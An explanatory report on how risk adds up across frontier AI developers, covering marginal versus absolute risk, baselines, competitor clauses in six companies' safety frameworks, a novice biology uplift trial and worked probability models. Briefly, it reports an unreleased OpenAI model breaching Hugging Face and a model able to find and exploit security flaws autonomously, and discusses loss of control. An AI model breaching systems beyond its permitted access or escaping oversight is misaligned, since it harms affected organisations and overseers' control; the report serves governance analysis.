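# Aggregate risk from many AI developers that each claim to add little

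## What does a developer mean by "low marginal risk"?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, many of them assess whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure, and whether it could cause such harm on its own. A developer that chooses lighter safeguards may argue that its model lacks these dangerous abilities, or that the model's marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger from technology people already have. Many developers can make the second argument at once, each about its own model, and they might all be right even if the combined risk from their models is high.

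### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The research organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Safety frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

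Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "then" is a set of safeguards: refusals, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes a further test in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough to deploy the model or keep training it.

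Capabilities are a proxy here for risk, which is much harder to observe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and points out that regulators in other industries limit it directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to set such limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds. For release decisions, they recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable.

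### A level and a difference

*Absolute risk* is the total probability and severity of harm from a system or a set of systems. This follows safety standards, which define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Marginal risk* is the difference in risk between the world with a given model and a stated baseline world without it. *Aggregate risk* is the absolute risk from all developers' models together.

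When a developer says its model has low marginal risk, it means that the model adds little to what is already available. This differs from saying that the model is below a risk threshold, which is about the level the model reaches, and either statement can be true when the other is false. Suppose four companies have released models that cross a biological threshold and a fifth releases a similar one. The fifth model is also above the threshold, but it may add very little risk. If instead no model has come near the threshold until one company releases a model just beneath it, that company can truthfully say its model is below the threshold, even though the model may add more risk than any earlier release.

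When other developers release comparable models, the risk level of a developer's own model stays the same, but its difference from what is already available shrinks. Each such release therefore makes it easier for the developer to claim low marginal risk.

Some thresholds already contain a comparison. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry refers to meaningful help for novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. Both measure a difference, but from a fixed baseline, so the result behaves like an absolute level that a rival's release cannot lower. For aggregate risk, the important question is whether a developer's baseline rises as other developers release models.

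### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the comparison world from which a developer measures marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several that developers could use:

- **Human performance.** Evaluators compare the model with people on specific tasks. This is informative about ability and much less so about harm. A skilled virologist may refuse to help an attacker and can only be in one place, while a model can serve thousands of people at once.
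- **The world at an earlier date, such as 2023.** The comparison stays fixed. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed date ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, and that it could handicap a developer whose rivals accept weaker safeguards.
- **The developer's own previous model.** The baseline moves up with each release, so a developer that releases often will tend to report small steps.
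- **A competitor's model.** The baseline moves whenever a rival releases something stronger, whether or not the rival was careful.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, focus on the most important part of choosing a baseline, which is whether it includes modern AI models. A pre-AI baseline is a world without them, for example one with only the technology of 2023, though the label is a little loose because chatbots were already in wide use that year. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied.

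An invented example shows how much this matters. Researchers ask novices to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would have to master. With the help of a new model, M, 20% of them succeed. The researchers repeat the test under other conditions and get the results below.

| Comparison | Success rate in the comparison | Difference made by M (20%) | What the developer could report |
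|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60% | 40 points lower | "Well short of expert level" |
| Novices with the tools of 2023 | 5% | 15 points higher | "A fourfold increase" |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 14% | 6 points higher | "A moderate step" |
| Novices with the best competitor's model | 19% | 1 point higher | "Negligible marginal risk" |

Suppose also that ten groups a year attempt the procedure with bad intentions, and that each uses the best tool it can get. The expected number of successes a year is 0.5 with the tools of 2023, 1.9 with the models already on the market, and 2.0 with M. M's marginal risk is therefore 1.5 successes a year against the pre-AI baseline and 0.1 against the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct and come from the same evidence. A reader who learns only that the marginal risk is negligible cannot tell that the total is 2.0, or that it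 has quadrupled.

This is why Alaga and Chen worry about a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns about using existing models as the baseline. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about risk factors, and to be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to give up the post-AI comparison.

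In a world without AI, no AI system can escape human control, so the baseline risk of loss of control is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for loss of control because such scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

### Where the comparison came from

The idea entered AI policy through an argument about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some researchers had shown that such models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that the same information was on the internet, so the demonstration did not establish that the models made anyone less safe. They proposed that an analysis of misuse should go through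 six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what the open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show an increase in risk.

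Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in only one. That case was the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, where attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone, users can easily get around the guardrails, and good defences were hard to find.

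The ambiguity about baselines goes back to this debate. In an earlier policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and others invited readers to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. In Alaga and Chen's terms, closed models are a post-AI baseline and pre-existing technologies are a pre-AI baseline. Comparing open models with closed ones is useful in a dispute about whether to publish a model's weights, because it isolates the effect of openness. The comparison serves a different purpose when a developer uses it to decide how much protection its own model needs. Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework was not complete enough for release decisions. It did not weigh benefits against risks, it left out risks nobody had yet thought of, and it could not make developers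 coordinate.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to test open releases against existing tools and proprietary models, on the grounds that a model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also reports that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with these baselines.

### Why developers prefer differences

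The idea is popular for a good reason. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context, and leave little evidence. AI developers have no equivalent of the historical component failure rates that nuclear engineers can often start from.

A comparison needs less information because some of the unknowns cancel. In the example of model M, nobody knows whether ten groups or a hundred will attempt the procedure. The expected number of successes could therefore vary tenfold, but M raises each group's chance from 19% to 20% either way. However, the public would very much like to know how many groups will try, and the comparison leaves that out.

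Other fields make similar comparisons. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an AI system against the process it will replace, because the facts needed to score either one alone are often delayed, costly or unknowable. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Both compare a new system with something it is meant to improve on or replace. But a new AI model more often joins its rivals on the market, so the total risk may rise even if the new model is no worse than they are.

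Some researchers try to quantify the pre-AI comparison. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattack scenarios first assuming that attackers gain no significant benefit from AI, and then assuming that all of them use it fully. The difference is a contribution from AI as a whole, and dividing it among developers would take a further step.

### Measuring an increment

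The most direct way to measure what AI adds is an experiment in which some people have it and others do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or instruction in technique.

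The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's 6.6%, and also with LLMs raising it to about 17%.

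So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the main results proved too sparse, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat without transforming what they could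 do. Hong and colleagues warn against taking this as a worst case for frontier models. They note that newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors, and that novices' ability to get help from LLMs will probably change as people grow used to them. The trial also does not measure what LLMs could do when combined with further tools, such as software that automates laboratory work.

This trial used a pre-AI baseline, since the researchers blocked LLM tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues therefore measured the joint effect of three companies' models, and no single company can infer its own marginal risk from the result.

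A trial against a post-AI baseline would give one group the best existing models and the other group the new model as well, and it would have to be very large to detect a small difference. For model M, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives roughly 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%, which is about the size of the trial Hong and colleagues ran. Detecting a rise from 19% to 20% with the same reliability would take about 25,000 people in each group. A developer that claims a negligible difference from a competitor's model will therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues caution that strong scores on tests of biological knowledge may overstate how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

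## What do the companies' safety frameworks say about other developers?

Several of the largest developers compare themselves with rivals in their safety frameworks. A *competitor clause* is a passage that lets a developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Williams and colleagues reviewed the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 (METR's twelve and one from Shanghai AI Lab) and found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) consider risk relative to competitors' models, some openly and some only by implication.

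The clauses are fairly new. OpenAI's first framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's (2024) had none, and Anthropic's first policy (2023) had one that applied only in an extreme emergency. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all six companies published versions in which competitors' models could matter in more situations. The frameworks also change quickly. Google DeepMind published three versions in sixteen months, and Anthropic rewrote its policy again in 2026. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same versions of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks that Williams and colleagues had read.

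OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind consider competitors when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs. Meta and Microsoft, and possibly Amazon, consider them earlier, when deciding whether a model counts as dangerous. This matters because a developer that lowers the safeguards on a dangerous model has to acknowledge, at least internally, that the model is dangerous. If comparing a model with competitors' models keeps it below the threshold, the developer never has to add the extra safeguards, so it has nothing to lower or announce.

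### OpenAI's conditions

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area OpenAI sets a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. It tracks an area only if frontier AI makes a "net new" harm possible. A harm is net new if nobody could bring it about without frontier AI, using a fixed baseline of existing tools, such as those of 2021.

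Competitors enter at the next step, in a section called "Marginal risk". Another developer might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
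- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI has to confirm the competitor's behaviour rigorously, but it only has to "assess" the effect on overall risk. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in the risk of such harm.

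OpenAI also makes the decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. No regulator or outside evaluator has to agree, and OpenAI does not say who would receive the supporting information.

The third condition sets a floor that depends on the other developer's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to just above 60% if it met the other conditions. The competitor could not then use an identical clause to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The floor therefore prevents two developers from undercutting each other in turn, but a third developer whose safeguards stop only 20% could still lower the floor for both.

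Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this risk by reviewing other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step. As the framework is worded, a competitor's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient in an ordinary release decision, without any public acknowledgement.

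OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

### How Anthropic's emergency exception grew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example, as Williams and colleagues recount, was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, when AI would help with the defence. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governmental authorities. The exception was based on needing a powerful model quickly to stop someone else, not on the idea that Anthropic would add little to the danger.

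In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause to its safety framework that was still there in May 2025. It says Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is on track to pass one imminently, without equivalent measures and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's stated reason is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is a marginal-risk argument with a post-AI baseline.

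The new condition for lowering safeguards is easier to meet than the old one, because the other developer need not be malicious or have finished its model. In 2023, Anthropic promised to consult the authorities before lowering its safeguards. From 2024, it promised instead that if it lowered them, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Unlike the other five companies, Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own. OpenAI promises to disclose its own adjustment, which could be tiny. If many developers are making small adjustments, the public needs to know the aggregate risk, which Anthropic's promise covers.

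The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic committed to "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". This floor resembles OpenAI's and has the same weakness. Like OpenAI, Anthropic used a fixed baseline for the earlier step, in which it compared a model's risk before safeguards with the world of 2023.

### Google DeepMind and collective protection

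In its second framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed this sentence in September 2025 but kept the reasoning. It wrote that some safeguards reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and that their social value falls considerably if other organisations don't use them.

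The more specific passage in the September version is about securing model weights against theft. Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The idea is that a thief gains little from breaking into a well-guarded company if a comparable model is easier to get elsewhere. Google DeepMind may also adjust the levels if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

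The comparison changed slightly between the two versions. The February text, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, used widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September text used publicly available models that have weaker security. The earlier wording required at least that there be no sign the comparison model was harmful. The later wording dropped that requirement, so a company could compare its model with one that had already contributed to serious harm.

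Google DeepMind's clause permitting adjustments sets no minimum and does not require the company to announce any adjustment. But the company narrowed the clause in September. The February version could have affected the whole framework, whereas the explicit permission to adjust now covers security levels.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from threat scenarios that could produce a catastrophe, such as a small group of people with modest skills learning to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta promises to stop developing a critical model if it cannot mitigate the risk.

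The test works when only one model makes the harm possible, but it fails when either of two models would be enough. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that is sufficient for an attack, and no other tool is. An assessor testing A's model imagines the world without it. The attack is still possible with B's model, so the assessor concludes that A's model is not critical. The assessor then clears B's model for the same reason, even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed.

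Philosophers and lawyers call such a harm *overdetermined* because it has several sufficient causes and would still occur if any one of them were removed. The problem gets worse as more developers catch up, because each additional model gives the other developers another excuse to say that their own models add little risk.

The order of release also matters. If A's model comes out first, it meets the definition of critical until B's model arrives, and then no longer does, even though A's model hasn't changed. B's model never meets the definition. A developer that trails the frontier by a few months could therefore avoid the critical threshold every time.

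Meta defines its two lower thresholds, "high" and "moderate", by how much a model helps someone towards a threat scenario. A second model could meet these thresholds if Meta measured the help against a world without AI. But the Frontier Model Forum describes Meta as looking for outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, "including other frontier models". If Meta uses that baseline for the lower thresholds as well, a second model will look almost as harmless under them as under the highest one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

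OpenAI's criteria show how small the necessary change is. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework, and it uses the same phrase, "net new". But OpenAI's baseline is a world without frontier AI, while Meta's is a world without one particular model. Under OpenAI's criteria, A's and B's models both enable a net new harm.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the words "currently available"

Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. It considers how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". This baseline changes over time, so Microsoft could rate a model lower than it would have rated an equally capable one a year earlier.

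Open-weight models are a more practical comparison than a competitor's closed model. Microsoft can download and test them directly, whereas it would have to rely on public claims about a closed model's abilities and safeguards. Attackers can also download open-weight models and keep copies, so it is more reasonable to assume that the comparison model will remain available, but this also means that the baseline will rarely fall.

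Amazon's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks refer to "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user. Amazon does not specify whether existing tools include other companies' models. Williams and colleagues think they might, so they count the clause among the six, though it is the weakest case. The example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline.

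The answer could determine whether a model needs safeguards. In the previous section's invented example, Model M raised novices' success rate by fifteen percentage points compared with the tools of 2023, but by only one point compared with the best competitor's model. Fifteen points could well be material uplift, but one point probably is not. Amazon could therefore truthfully report either that the model had crossed its threshold or that it had not, depending on what it counted as a tool.

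The clauses compare as follows:

| Developer and version | What the comparison can change | Comparison world | Disclosure in the clause | Floor in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A competitor's model above a threshold, without comparable safeguards | The adjustment, with information to show that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger | Above the competitor's level |
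| Anthropic, May 2025 | Required safeguards | A competitor past a threshold, or about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own | Above the competitor's level, according to the Frontier Model Forum |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels | Publicly available models with weaker security | None | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model is "critical" | A world that lacks only the model in question | None | None |
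| Microsoft, February 2025 | A model's risk level | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | None | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model crosses a threshold | Public research and existing tools, possibly including other models | None | None |

Each company judges for itself whether the comparison holds. Williams and colleagues also point out that the frameworks contain no method for assessing a competitor's model or safeguards.

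### The reasons companies give

Only Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses at any length, according to Williams and colleagues. Anthropic's reason is that only a small increment of risk would be attributable to it. OpenAI argues that another developer's unprotected model raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind makes a similar point in its brief remark about social value. All of these arguments depend on the assumption that an attacker whom one company turns away will get much the same help from another. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm, as a later section discusses.

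Competition is the other likely reason, although Williams and colleagues found that no company explicitly cites it in its framework. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps expensive ones while its competitors do not may fall behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

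This use of marginal risk would look odd in most safety-critical industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They know of one parallel, in research on dangerous viruses, where people sometimes consider the added risk from one more laboratory to be low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight. A regulator that licenses all of them can count them, while no AI developer's framework makes anyone responsible for counting AI developers.

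### The industry's own warning

In June 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum were the same six companies whose clauses Williams and colleagues later identified. In a report that month, the Forum warned that a moving baseline could lead to "risk creep". Several models might each add too little risk to cross any company's threshold for a "net new" harm, but together produce a large increase over time. The Forum also warned that an irresponsible developer could release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone else.

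This admission describes how six companies could all follow their frameworks correctly and still end up with a high total risk. Each company compares its new model with those already available. Once that model is released, the next company includes it in its own comparison, so the original starting point is lost unless somebody records it.

The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question that would benefit from common practices, and did not recommend giving up the moving baseline. As one possible approach, it said developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. That would make it harder for a company to fall behind its peers, but it would not reduce a total risk that was already too high. If "current" means whatever the industry is doing at the time, the standard could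 also weaken along with the industry's safeguards.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

Williams and colleagues give no example of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Outsiders would probably notice if OpenAI did so under its marginal-risk section, because OpenAI has promised to announce it. They might notice if Anthropic did so under its 2025 clause, because Anthropic promised a statement about overall risk. The other clauses could affect decisions without any public sign. If Meta or Microsoft assigned a model to a lower risk level because similar models exist, outsiders could not distinguish it from a model that was never very capable.

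In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This one has no competitor clause, and it also covers smaller disasters, from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so this second document is the one with legal force there.

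That could limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI still judges what is acceptable, and it includes "insights from other deployed models" among its sources for assessing risk. The new document also did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

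In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects the announcement to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, and to signs that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of its standards, with stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI.

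OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this judgement under the Preparedness Framework and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version, whose marginal-risk section covers both High and Critical systems. Under that version, if a competitor released a model like Astra with weaker protection, OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards against cyberattacks as long as it met the three conditions.

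## How do small risks from many developers add up?

OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its safeguards only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. To judge this well, it would need to know how the risk from its own model combines with the risk from everyone else's. Ten developers that each carry a 1% risk can produce a total risk of 1% or nearly 10%, depending on whether their accidents have a common cause. Two models that are fairly harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real probabilities, so the worked examples use invented ones.

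### Independent accidents

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident, for example by losing control of a model, and that an accident at one makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all ten do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one accident. For N developers who each have a risk p, the formula is:

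total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Over ten years there are a hundred chances for an accident instead of ten, and the total reaches 63%.

When each risk is small, the total is only slightly less than their sum. The tenth developer adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly total, so an honest assessment would put its marginal risk at nearly the full 1%. The total is high simply because there are ten developers. If the public would accept a 1% yearly risk from the whole industry, each of the ten could add only about 0.1%.

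Now suppose that all ten rely on the same method of controlling their models, and that the method has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone. Each developer's own risk is still 1%, but so is the total. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If each developer has a separate risk q and they all share a further risk s, the formula becomes:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^N

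The table keeps each developer's risk at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared cause.

| Part of each developer's risk that is shared | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Chance that all ten have one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A shared cause makes it less likely that any accident happens, but if one does, every developer has one at the same time. The average is one accident per decade in every row. The bottom row is not necessarily the safest, because severity matters too. Governments might be able to contain one runaway model a decade but not ten at once.

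The risk from a method that developers share also depends on why it might fail. If the method has an independent 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in ten years. If there is instead a 1% chance that the method doesn't work at all, the total risk stays at 1% however long the developers use it.

### Substitutes

Misuse risks can combine very differently, because an attacker may need only one suitable model. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack in a given year is 1%, and that any one of three unguarded models would raise it to 6%. Once one is available, the other two give attackers nothing new. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the risk at 6%, so its marginal risk is zero. But if all three withdrew their models, the risk would fall to 1%, so together they add five percentage points even though their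 marginal risks sum to zero.

Game theorists have a way of dividing the five points, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They imagine the developers releasing their models one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds when its turn comes:

a developer's share = the average, over all orders, of (risk just after its release − risk just before it)

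Three developers can release their models in six orders. Whoever goes first adds five points and the others add nothing. Each developer goes first in two of the six orders, so its share is (5 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 1.67 points.

These shares always add up to the total risk, which makes them useful for dividing responsibility, as a later section discusses. However, they do not predict the effect of one developer acting alone. If only one of the three withdrew its model, the risk would not fall at all, even though that developer's share is 1.67 points. The shares also shrink as more developers join. With ten developers in the same position, each would have a share of half a point. A regulator that approved every developer with a share below one point would approve all ten, and the total risk would still be five points.

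This example assumes that attackers can switch freely from one model to another, and the next section looks at when they can.

### Complements

Models can also make each other more dangerous. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warned that a family of models might together exceed a catastrophic risk threshold even though each is below it. Attackers might combine several models that had each looked safe in testing. Kasirzadeh was criticising the first version of Anthropic's policy. Its definition of a catastrophe applied to one model at a time, because it required devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it.

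Suppose an attack requires two steps, and attackers without AI have a 10% chance of completing each. Their chance of completing both is 1%. Developer A's model raises the chance of success at the first step to 40% but doesn't help with the second. Developer B's model raises the chance at the second step to 40% but doesn't help with the first. Attackers with either model alone succeed 4% of the time (40% × 10%), an increase of three percentage points. Attackers with both succeed 16% of the time (40% × 40%), an increase of fifteen points.

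B's researchers could easily miss this. If A's model is already on the market, they might compare attackers who use only B's model with attackers who use only A's. Both groups succeed 4% of the time, so the researchers report that their model has no marginal risk. But marginal risk is the difference between the world with B's model and the world without it, and attackers in the world with B's model can use both models. Their success rate rises from 4% to 16%, so the marginal risk of B's model is 12 percentage points. To measure that, the researchers would have to give their test subjects both models.

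Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to predict what happens when several models interact, but doubts that the results would carry over easily to the real world. I expect general-purpose models from rival companies to be substitutes more often than complements, because they tend to be good at the same things. A chatbot and specialised software seem more likely to complement each other.

### Moving baselines

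Suppose the yearly risk from all AI models starts at 1%, and forty successive releases each raise it by 5% of its current level. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over what was already available, but together the releases raise the risk to about 7% (1.05^40 ≈ 7.04).

The releases look equally modest in relative terms, but the later ones add much more risk. The first adds 0.05 percentage points and the fortieth adds 0.34. This is one reason for developers to express increases in risk in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues argue they should. Their example is that a 5% rise in deaths would be much worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. If every release could add at most 0.05 points, the risk after forty releases would be 3% instead of 7%, but that is still three times the original level.

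The Frontier Model Forum called this process "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues compare it to boiling a frog in slowly heated water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth, which happens when risk repeatedly rises by a fixed percentage. It argues especially against letting developers justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

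### More developers and smaller steps

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks problems like these discredit the whole approach. In *Inkhaven*, a list of posts he planned for his newsletter *The Real AI* in 2026, he called judging AI development and deployment by marginal risk "a ridiculous idea". He gave his reasons in a post titled "Marginal risk is BS".

Krueger argues that a developer can satisfy any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. Forty releases that each raise the risk by 5% multiply it by 7.0, and eighty releases that each raise it by 2.5% multiply it by 7.2. The total risk is about the same, but each assessment looks more reassuring. Krueger says that a limit on the rate of increase could deal with this if there were only one developer, but that he hasn't seen anyone propose such a limit.

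Even a limit on how fast risk may increase would fail if several developers each had their own allowance. In Krueger's example, ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, and the total goes up by about 10%. If they kept this up for a year, the risk would reach 3.3 times its original level. One company alone would raise it by 13%.

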